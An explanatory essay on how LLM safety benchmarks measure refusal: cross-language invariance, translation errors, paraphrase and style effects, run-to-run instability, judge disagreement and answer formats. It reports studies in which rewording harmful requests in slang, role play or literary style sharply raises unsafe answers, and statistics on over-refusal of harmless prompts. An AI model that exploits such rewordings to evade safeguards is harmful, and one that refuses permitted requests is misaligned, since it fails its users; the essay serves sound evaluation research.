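To separate γ from τ, the researchers needed anchors, which are prompts that behave alike across languages. The standard iterative selection procedure left none, since a prompt that behaves alike in Korean and English may not do so in Javanese. Dropping a filter that excluded prompts models nearly always pass or fail produced anchors, but their range of difficulty was so narrow that language difficulty and the average gap became almost inseparable (a correlation of 0.94). The researchers therefore devised a procedure that uses Lord's χ², a statistic that compares an item's estimated parameters between groups, to find 40 prompts that vary comparatively little across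 languages. The response model holds the gaps for those 40 prompts close to zero.

The other 275 prompts get a horseshoe prior, which pulls most gaps towards zero but allows a few to be very large. This suits a benchmark in which most translations work and a few go wrong. If most prompts had shifted, the prior would tend to move their common shift into the estimate of the language's overall difficulty, much as the smallest-total rule does in the five-prompt example.

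Two checks on the anchors had mixed results. Logistic regression, which doesn't rely on the fitted scale, gave a median test statistic of 20.0 for the anchors and 51.8 for the other candidates, but the median effect sizes were close, at 0.056 for the anchors and 0.063 for the others. It also flagged anchors for non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, and non-anchors in an average of 5.6. With this many responses, even small differences are statistically significant, so the flags don't show how much the slopes vary. They are still evidence against equal discriminations and against the idea that most prompts work alike across languages.

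For the other check, the researchers simulated answers so that they knew which prompts had gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, split evenly between harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the gaps ran in the same direction, 60% were faulty, worse than choosing at random. With gaps resembling the real estimates, 27% were faulty. The researchers acknowledge that this last simulation is partly circular, because the estimates depend on the chosen anchors.

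### English is often the weak point

English had the highest overall rate of unsafe answers in this data, and it was the worst of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. Earlier work had led people to expect models to be least safe in low-resource languages, which have little text to train on.

Settings of the same model behave almost identically, so the configurations in that count are not fully independent. A rerun with one configuration per model gave 6 of 16, nearly the same proportion. The reversal is clearest in xAI's Grok models, which gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. Among Grok configurations without extended reasoning, the figures were 35% and 19%.

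The gaps for individual prompts follow a different pattern. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English after accounting for the language's overall offset. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Swahili's gaps average 0.60 in absolute size, compared with 0.89 in Javanese and 0.78 in Korean. Swahili therefore seems to have more gaps that make prompts harder, but not larger gaps in general.

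These gaps are more than noise, since estimates of them from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90. Including τ also helped the response model predict hidden answers. The chance that the model ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one rose from 0.887 to 0.939. With all answers from one company's models hidden, τ still raised this chance by 0.027 on average, so different companies' models share some of the gaps. For an entirely hidden language, τ didn't help, because there were no answers from which to estimate it.

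The pattern by harm domain is much weaker than it first appears. Among the 100 largest gaps that made a prompt harder, theft has the highest average gap, at 4.02 across 18 entries, while weapons averages 2.70 across 16. The researchers suggest that safety transfers less well for concrete, physical harms than for abstract ones such as discrimination. But at least eight of the 18 theft entries are versions of a single prompt, which asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. Without those eight, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. Child abuse has the second-highest average, 3.90, but only two entries. The evidence for weapons is better because its listed prompts include different requests, such as ones about mailing anthrax and household poisons. Overall, language and harm category together explain only 8% of the variation in the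 gaps.

### Mistranslation and other suspects

Translation can damage a benchmark item by changing its meaning. In Bengali, the hot-wiring prompt became a question about how to warm a car. In Chinese, a prompt about slipping a drug into someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it. In a third prompt, "drugs" became "medicine", so a question about selling drugs to children sounds like one about pharmacy. Models may answer such prompts because the translations are milder, which would make the models look less safe in those languages than in English.

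*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the MultiJail translations as manually verified by native speakers. For the invariance study, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into those languages. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, for a total of 11%. Six of those 40 were among the 50 largest gaps, where about two would be expected by chance.

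Across the whole benchmark, however, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. The gaps had a correlation of about −0.10 with automatic quality scores and −0.01 with the native speakers' ratings. These figures are compatible with the six bad cases, because a few extreme prompts barely change a rank correlation over hundreds. The automatic scores agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, with average correlations of 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese, so translation quality may explain somewhat more than 1% of the variation.

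Capability benchmarks have the same flaw, but its effect is different. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that translation errors were associated with accuracy about 6 to 8 percentage points lower but mostly left the ranking of models unchanged. One Danish translation turned a question about stopping distance into one about stopping time. An error like this tends to lower every model's score, whereas a softened safety prompt may affect only the models that respond to the new meaning.

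The researchers looked for three other explanations of their results:

- **Failure to understand.** Grok might have looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. In an audit of English and the three lowest-resource languages, removing answers that showed incomprehension, along with blocked and invalid ones, changed Grok's unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. English was still the worst.
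- **Unreliable judging.** The size of a gap was only weakly related to disagreement between judges (a correlation of 0.10). Judges did disagree more often on the 100 largest gaps, 18% of the time compared with 10% elsewhere.
- **Cultural mismatch.** Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asks for a person's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Without similar ratings for well-translated prompts that had small gaps, it's impossible to say whether 12 of 30 is unusually many.

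Even when judges rarely disagree, they may all make the same error in a given language. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, generated customer-support dialogues the same way in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and still found that judges were unreliable on qualities of a whole conversation unless they were calibrated for the language.

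Checking translations for errors is an easy precaution. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had language models check whether each translated request preserved the original meaning and harmful intent, then repeated the comparison using only the requests that passed. A gap that remains after this step is less likely to come from the translation, though the checkers can miss the same errors as the translator.

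### How much depends on the chosen models and language

All the prompts were originally written in English, which is a harder problem than mistranslation because their slang and framing may work better as attacks in English. The researchers argue against this explanation because only some companies' models show the reversal, and that argument has some force. They also note that the reversal appears on a second benchmark, XSafety, but this adds little because the XSafety prompts were also translated from English. A fair test would need prompts that native speakers wrote in each language and that were then matched for severity.

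The choice of English as the reference language affects which prompts show the largest gaps more than it affects the ranking of models. The researchers refitted the response model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. English remained the worst language for 19 to 22 configurations, and the ranking of models by θ was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between references. But any two lists of the 100 largest gaps had only about 55 entries in common. That is far more than chance would give, but a developer using such a list to decide which translations to repair would choose quite different prompts depending on the reference. All the refits kept the same 40 anchors, so they don't show how much the list depends on the choice of anchors.

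The sample also leaves out smaller open models, which can behave differently on the same benchmark. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B were substantially less safe outside English on MultiJail. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that open models' compliance with HarmBench prompts could rise or fall in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the original English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation.

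When that study replaced generic details in the prompts with local groups, institutions and events, most models became slightly safer. But even with the wording otherwise unchanged, fewer than half of the requests that drew unsafe responses did so in both the generic and local versions. A translated benchmark can therefore miss failures that users in the target culture would encounter, even if every translation is accurate.

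Differences between languages can be small on average. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models' scores in English with their scores across four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both, and the other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because English makes up a quarter of the four-language set, this comparison understates the gap between English and the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three. DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o scored slightly higher across the four languages than in English.

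A small average difference can also hide opposite changes in refusal and over-refusal. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. A second model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Both models received the same translations, so the results can't both be explained by translation making the prompts milder overall.

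## Rewording the same request

Translation is one way to reword a request, but a model may also refuse one English wording and answer another. An item family is a request and its phrasing variants, which are rewordings that should keep its content and intent. Yu and colleagues found that few safety benchmarks test the same prompt in different wordings, so a typical score depends partly on which wording of each request the benchmark's makers happened to write.

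### Three effects of a new wording

This invented table gives pass rates for two equally safe models on 100 harmful requests. The requests are the same in every row.

| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 80% | 80% |
| Plain instruction, run again | 82% | 77% |
| Technical terms | 65% | 65% |
| Slang | 80% | 65% |

Technical terms make the requests harder for both models to refuse, so both pass rates fall and the models stay level. Slang makes the requests harder for only model B to refuse, so model A looks safer. The second row shows chance variation. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and an answer in the next.

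Chance can put either model ahead in a single run, but that gap shrinks towards zero as the evaluator averages more runs, while the gap in slang remains. Only a wording that is harder for some models than for others has a lasting effect on the ranking of equally safe models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which examines leaderboards for AI agents, leaves one kind of shared effect out of its reliability formula because an equal shift for every model doesn't change their order. Shared effects still matter to anyone who reads a pass rate as an absolute level of safety or compares two benchmarks written in different styles.

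### Response models for item families

A response model can give each lasting effect its own term. On the scale of log odds, the one-parameter version becomes

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b − w − u

Here b is the request's difficulty, w is the extra difficulty this wording adds for every model, and u is the extra difficulty it adds for this particular model. Chance has no separate term because P is already a probability. In the table, the fall from 80% to 65% lowers the log odds by 0.77. For technical terms, w is 0.77, while for slang, w is zero and u is 0.77 for model B. A nonzero u is a form of DIF that compares single models instead of groups.

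With many requests in several wordings each, there are too many values of w to estimate one by one. Analysts can instead treat the values as draws from a bell curve and estimate its spread, an approach called random item effects. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, observes that analysts commonly treat test takers this way but treat items as fixed. He argues that random items also make sense and can help analysts explain why items are difficult and investigate DIF. This is useful to safety evaluators because the estimated spread also covers wordings that nobody has written yet, provided the tested ones are a fair sample.

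A testlet is a set of test items that share material, such as several questions about one reading passage. An item family, such as five wordings of one request, is an extreme case. *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets* (Bradlow, Wainer and Wang, 1998) extends the standard response model with a term for how a particular test taker does on a particular testlet, beyond what the general trait level predicts. If an AI model is unusually lax about one request, its failures on all five wordings then count largely as one fact about that request. The method needs a lot of data, though. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke point out in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* that it requires enough items in each testlet and enough test takers, and a safety study may have only five wordings and a few dozen AI models.

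Analysts can also regress difficulty on features of the wording:

difficulty = β₀ + β₁ × (question form) + β₂ × (technical terms) + … + error

Each coefficient is the average change in difficulty associated with a feature, and the error term covers whatever the features don't explain. De Boeck and Partchev distinguish features of an item from features of a person-item pair in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*. Here, the "person" is a model. "Written in slang" is an item feature, so its coefficient applies to every model. To test whether slang is harder for one company's models than for others, we can add a pair feature, "written in slang and answered by that company's model."

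### What extra wordings are worth

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 requests in five wordings each, and a model's results on two wordings of the same request correlate at 0.6. For n requests in k wordings with a within-family correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

nk / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 147

If the model passes 70% of the prompts, an analyst who ignores the families will report a 95% margin of error of ±4.0 points, when the correct margin is ±7.4 points.

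One wording of each request would have given 100 prompts, and the 400 extra prompts add only as much precision as 47 new requests would. Even an unlimited number of wordings couldn't raise the total above the equivalent of 100/0.6, or 167, requests. An evaluator who wants a more precise pass rate should therefore write new requests, and use variants to find out how much wording matters. The loss may be smaller when two models answer the same prompts, because it then depends on the correlation between differences in their results. That correlation may be lower, since a request that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

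Adding requests to a benchmark reduces the error from the choice of items, but the error from wording shrinks only as wordings are added (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing, 2026). Suppose a change of style typically moves a model's pass rate by 5 points. A benchmark in a single style then has a standard error of at least 5 points as a measure of behaviour across styles, however many requests it has. Using five styles would reduce that minimum to 2.2 points. In Messing's simulations, ordinary confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed without allowing for the choice of wording or judge.

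Messing also analysed a safety benchmark and attributed less than 0.5% of the variance to prompt wording, meaning the wording of the judge's instructions. The figure therefore doesn't show that rewording the requests has little effect.

### Variation between identical runs

Evaluators need to know how often verdicts change when the wording stays the same before they can attribute a change to rewording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperature settings, which control how randomly it chooses words. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows how many prompts received more than one label across five runs.

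| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

At temperature 0, a model always takes the most probable next word, but small numerical differences in the computation can still change the answer. The judge also sometimes labels identical answers differently. Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. Some label changes are only to or from partial compliance. Across all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of prompts received more than one label, but this fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

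Requests for copyrighted text, which also differed from the other categories in the HarmBench analysis, were much less stable than the rest. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of 20 runs produced the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests. Larsen sorted the prompts into these categories by keyword, so the boundaries are rough.

If a study runs each of five wordings once, some mixed results are likely even if wording has no effect. Larsen's figures give a rough idea of how many, but they come from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent. Overall pass rates vary much less than individual verdicts because changes in opposite directions offset each other. If 10% of 440 prompts received a different verdict on a second run, with either direction equally likely, the overall rate would typically move by about 1.5 points.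 A difference of up to 3 points could then easily be due to chance.

### Measured effects of style

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 harmful requests written as plain instructions, and 20 variants of each. It tests the variants on eight models, all now old. The table shows the percentage of plain requests that each model fulfilled, followed by the change in percentage points for four of the variants. A positive change means fewer refusals.

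| Model | Plain | Question | Slang | Technical terms | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +19 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | +3 | +15 | +4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +2 | +5 | +10 | −4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 | +9 | +10 | +8 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | +17 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −8 | −4 | +13 | +19 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 | −11 | +16 | +30 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | −11 | 0 | +8 | +28 |

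Using technical terms had a fairly similar effect across models, raising the log-odds of fulfilment by 0.4 to 0.9 in every one. The effect of role play depended heavily on the model, with changes in log-odds ranging from −0.3 to 2.8. Phrasing requests as questions made no clear difference to five models but made the other three noticeably more likely to refuse.

These differences are large enough to reverse model rankings. GPT-4o fulfilled fewer plain requests than Vicuna (30% against 35%) but more requests in slang (42% against 31%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this 16-point change in the gap between the two models.

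Some SORRY-Bench variants tested comprehension as well as refusal. When Xie and colleagues encoded the requests, most models produced nonsense, which counted as refusal, and fulfilment fell by 15 to 68 points. GPT-4o was better at reading encoded text, and its fulfilment rose by 12 and 16 points on two of the four encodings.

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in newer models. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary and scholarly styles. Across 31 models, 3.8% of answers to the original requests were unsafe, compared with 36.8% to 64.7% of answers to the rewrites, depending on the style.

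The rise also varied by developer, from 14 percentage points for Anthropic to 72.5 for Moonshot AI. Subtracting each rise from the rate on the rewrites implies that Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to about 3% of the originals and 17% of the rewrites, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so for about 2% of the originals and 74% of the rewrites.

The rewrites appear to have affected some models more than others, rather than only revealing existing differences that the original prompts were too easy to show. If the rewrites had shifted every model by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the original rates should have been under 1% for Anthropic and more than 8% for Kimi K2.5. The actual rates do not seem to fit that pattern, though they are imprecise because they rest on few failures. A common trait still explains part of the variation in scores, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found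 that scores on this benchmark share a factor with scores on plainer refusal tests.

The effect of the rewrites also depended on the harm domain. Average unsafe rates for the three broad risk categories were within three points of each other, but individual models had opposite patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gave unsafe answers to 26% of the cyber prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 did worst on weapons, with 91% unsafe answers, compared with 75% on cyber. An average over domains and styles would not show these differences.

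However, the rewrites change more than the style, because they also ask the model to interpret a text. The judges also had instructions to label an answer unsafe when in doubt, which probably affects long interpretations more often than plain refusals and so may exaggerate the gap.

### The effect of a single word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested the effect of smaller wording changes on eight open models. They collected at least ten answers to each prompt to reduce the influence of chance. Adding one unrelated, harmful-sounding word to the end of a harmful request raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered the rate by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word with little influence changed the rate by at most 2 points.

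They also ranked more than 71,000 words by how strongly each one pushed a model towards refusal. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, and 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. The effect of word choice is therefore partly shared and partly specific to each model. If a benchmark happens to use many words that one model is especially sensitive to, that model will look stricter than it would with other vocabulary.

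Some of the synonyms changed the request. Two language models that had not written the replacements judged that only 61% and 79% of them preserved the original request. For another set of replacements, which drew on each model's own word ranking, the figures were 33% and 53%. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs from the first set that both judges accepted, the reduction in refusals shrank from 3–28 points to 2–16. Most of the remaining reductions were still distinguishable from zero, so wording seems to affect refusals even when the meaning stays the same, though no human annotators checked the pairs.

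Refusals can also fall with little increase in harm. Similar replacements in harmful requests lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, but an automated rating of how harmful the answers were rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### ParaGuard and the stability of over-refusal

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a dataset specifically for comparing members of the same family. ParaGuard starts from 2,000 prompts that three over-refusal benchmarks present as harmless. Software generated five variants of each by changing words, changing the level of formality, softening or strengthening keywords, or rewriting the whole request. A variant had to pass three automatic filters:

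- **Meaning.** Its numerical representation had to have a similarity of at least 0.60 to that of the original, where 1 means they point in the same direction.
- **Wording.** Its overlap in characters with the original could be at most 0.90, which removed trivial edits.
- **Risk.** Three classifiers together had to give it a safety score between 0.30 and 0.70.

The resulting corpus has about 10,000 prompts. Anonto and colleagues wrapped each prompt in a fixed safety instruction and ran nine models at temperature 0. They detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

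| Model | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% |

These rates don't show how often wording changed the result. Mistral 7B refused 499 of 10,724 prompts. It could have reached that total by refusing every wording in about 93 families, or only one wording in each of 499 families. In the first case wording would hardly matter, while in the second every refusal would depend on it.

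Anonto and colleagues devised a "confusion index" to measure how consistently a model refuses prompts. It compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered, using the model's internal representation of the words and the probabilities it assigns to them. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost equally often, but the index exceeded a threshold of 0.75 for 41% of Mistral's refusals and only 0.4% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen refuses more consistently.

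The average index was 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen, so the threshold greatly exaggerates the difference between them. The index also uses similar prompts from the whole dataset, so a refused prompt's neighbours may come from other families. The share of families with both refusals and answers would be easier to interpret, especially alongside the share that changes between identical runs.

The filters may also have let through rewordings that changed the meaning of the request. A similarity of 0.60 is a loose requirement, and sentences can score highly even when they differ in a word that determines whether the request is harmful. Anonto and colleagues describe one group of 436 prompts as similar on the surface but with "semantic drift". The risk filter is also odd because it selects prompts that the classifiers rate as borderline instead of confirming that they are harmless.

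The keyword search, like the string matching used for AdvBench, can also miss refusals. Xie and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword matching scored 0.37, while their fine-tuned judge scored 0.81. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about 10% of refusals were implicit. If models phrase refusals differently for different wordings of a request, the search will register changes in behaviour that didn't happen. ParaGuard also contains only requests meant to be harmless, so it can show whether over-refusal is stable but not whether models refuse harmful requests consistently.

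### When a rewording becomes a different request

Even a careful paraphrase can change what a safe answer is. Polite and curt versions of a question about how much paracetamol is dangerous call for the same information, but if the person adds that they feel hopeless, a good answer also has to address the risk of suicide. Specificity matters too. A model can reasonably explain in general terms why some chemicals explode but refuse to give quantities, and counting that difference as inconsistency would penalise good judgement.

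In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how loss of detail can look like an effect of wording. They removed the harmful parts of requests from a safety-training dataset and then reworded the harmless remainder in three steps. A model trained on the original dataset refused 71% of the harmless requests both before rewording and after the first step, which changed only the phrasing. The second step removed some qualifications, including the word "legally" in one example, and refusals fell to 64%. The third step reduced the requests to their general purpose, and refusals fell to 45%. Nearly all of the decline came after the requests had begun to lose content. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by keyword.

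Rewriting can also change the request on purpose. *OR-Bench*, one of the sources for ParaGuard, uses a language model to turn harmful prompts into safe ones that still look suspicious. The original and the rewrite don't belong in the same family, even if their vocabulary is similar.

Rewordings that add a stated purpose are harder to interpret. SORRY-Bench includes variants that add a justification or appeal to authority, and these raised fulfilment by as much as 67 points. The added purpose may make an answer appropriate if it is true, but a pretext leaves the request as harmful as before, and the model usually can't tell which it is. These variants are useful for testing whether a model resists manipulation, but poorly suited to testing whether it treats equivalent requests alike.

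Text similarity alone therefore can't establish that all variants measure the same construct, as Messing requires. Reviewers could instead decide what a safe answer to each variant would be, without seeing any model's results, and group variants only when the answer is the same. Reviewers won't always agree, as in the synonym study, where the two language-model judges gave different verdicts on 20% of the pairs. An evaluator should therefore check whether the findings hold without the disputed pairs.

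## Judges and answer formats as part of the measurement

Two benchmarks can use identically worded requests and still score a model differently, because only one is multiple choice or because their judges use different definitions of harm. A benchmark's method includes its answer format, its judge and the style of its prompts. Method variance is the part of the differences between models' scores that comes from the method rather than from the construct, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

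Suppose a judge fails any long answer on a harmful topic, even if the answer contains nothing dangerous. A model that explains its refusals will score badly in every harm domain, and a model that refuses in one line will score well. Scores will then correlate across domains, and an analyst could mistake the correlation for a single safety trait. A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't cause this problem.

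### Campbell and Fiske's test

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix as a way to detect method variance. The researcher measures several constructs with several methods and correlates every score with every other. For example, two hypothetical benchmarks, X and Y, might each score the same models on fraud and privacy.

| | Fraud, X | Privacy, X | Fraud, Y |
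|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, X | 0.55 | | |
| Fraud, Y | 0.70 | 0.35 | |
| Privacy, Y | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Fraud passes the test because the two benchmarks' fraud scores correlate at 0.70, compared with 0.55 between fraud and privacy scores within each benchmark. Privacy fails because the benchmarks' privacy scores correlate at only 0.40, so a model's privacy score on X predicts its fraud score on X better than its privacy score on Y.

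Scores that share neither a domain nor a benchmark correlate at 0.35, which could reflect a general tendency to refuse. Sharing a benchmark raises the correlation by 0.20, a rough measure of method variance. Sharing a domain raises it by 0.35 for fraud but only 0.05 for privacy.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Each benchmark comes with its own prompts and judge, so an ordinary comparison of two benchmarks can't show whether a difference comes from the prompts or the judges. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) chose five benchmarks that base their harm domains on the usage policies of major AI providers, and paired every prompt set with every judge, for 25 combinations. Each of 13 open models answered every prompt once, and all five judges graded the same answers.

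The table gives each scorer's judge, its standard for an unsafe answer, and the share of answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts that it marked unsafe. The last column is the average standard deviation of the scorer's unsafe rates when the prompt set changes.

| Scorer | Judge | What it looks for | Marked unsafe | Spread across prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | specific harmful details | 12% | 0.056 |
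| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | compliance that violates a policy | 29% | 0.090 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | any ethical concern | 35% | 0.139 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | a specific, convincing answer | 45% | 0.142 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | some level of answer | 97% | – |

Since the answers are the same in every row, the range from 12% to 97% comes entirely from the scoring. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also marked nearly every answer to the other prompt sets unsafe, so its scores barely differed between models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of analyses that depend on those differences.

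Across the 13 models, changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 0.155 in the unsafe rate, compared with 0.099 for changing the prompts. These standard deviations are too small to include the faulty scorer. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts alone, the other four scorers' average rates have a standard deviation of about 0.12, and adding the faulty one would raise it to about 0.29. The evidence that scoring matters more than prompts is thin. Scorers caused the larger variation for only 8 of the 13 models (one-sided p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

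The stability of the JailbreakBench scorer has been attributed to its strict threshold. That is plausible, but the scorer's unsafe rates are also low, which leaves them less room to vary. Scorers also agreed much more on some prompts than on others. Unsafe rates varied most between scorers (0.197) on the HarmEval prompts, which were selected with a toxicity classifier for their highly toxic language. The rates varied about half as much on the JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT prompts, which ask for things that a model could plainly provide.

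The choice of prompts and scorer mattered most for models in the middle of the ranking. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two models edited to remove their refusals stayed among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine of the 13 positions, and two other specialised models moved across six. Some of this movement is expected, since a model in the middle can move in both directions and often has a score close to those of other models. But a buyer is more likely to be choosing between models like these than between Gemma 2 and a model edited to stop refusing.

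The study can't show why the scorers disagree, because each one combines a judge model, a set of instructions, a scale and sometimes worked examples. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer may have failed because its instructions were too broad or because its judge, a small model from 2023, applied them badly.

### Which harm domains pass

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's test to ten harm domains. The first column of numbers is the average rank correlation between different benchmarks on the same domain, and the second is the average rank correlation between that domain and the other domains within one benchmark.

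| Harm domain | Same domain, different benchmark | Different domain, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
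| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The top four domains pass, but 13 models are too few for such small margins to mean much. A single correlation of 0.80 across 13 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.94. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks narrows this interval somewhat, though every pair uses the same models. The seven domains whose two correlations are within 0.03 of each other are best treated as ties.

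A tie between the two columns doesn't necessarily count against using an average score. The columns would be identical if all the domains depended on one tendency to refuse and the benchmarks' methods had no effect. They are close to identical for the first six domains, where every correlation is between 0.78 and 0.85. The cohort's mix of very lax and stricter models probably raises all these correlations.

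Different benchmarks rank the models quite differently on privacy, political campaigning and hate, even though each benchmark's rankings on these domains are much like its rankings on the others. An average that includes privacy therefore depends on which benchmark's version of privacy it uses.

The judges may not cause all of this disagreement, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched domains by their labels, and one benchmark's privacy prompts may ask for different things from another's. But they also found prompts where the scorers clearly applied different standards. When a prompt asks how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information, some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. On race and politics, scorers with a broad standard may even fail a refusal because it includes an explanation. Applying different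 scorers to one benchmark's privacy prompts and comparing the resulting model rankings would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

### Multiple choice and open questions

Answer format can also affect which benchmarks agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used three formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if they shared a concept (a regression coefficient of 0.138), but sharing a format had twice the effect (0.275). A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with free-response refusal benchmarks. These estimates depend on how formats are defined, though. The effect of a shared concept disappeared when the analysis distinguished only between benchmarks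 that were graded by a language model and those that were not.

The same paper found a similar pattern in bias tests. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender scores from different benchmarks did, which is the failure Campbell and Fiske's test is designed to detect.

These comparisons use different items in each format. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) instead gave five models the same 220 items in both formats, with answer options and as open questions. The table gives the share of answers counted as safe or, for the two knowledge tests, correct.

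| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The safety scores rose by about 5 to 20 points without the answer options, while the MMLU score fell by 9. Models may do better on MMLU with options because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. The options on a sycophancy item include the opinion that would please the user, and seeing it may make a model more likely to choose it.

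Gringras changed the scoring along with the answer format. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and checked them against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The results show that the two procedures aren't interchangeable, so a developer who reports an open-ended sycophancy score shouldn't compare it with a rival's multiple-choice score. But the judge may have been more lenient than the key, so the results can't show that models behave more safely when they answer open-ended questions.

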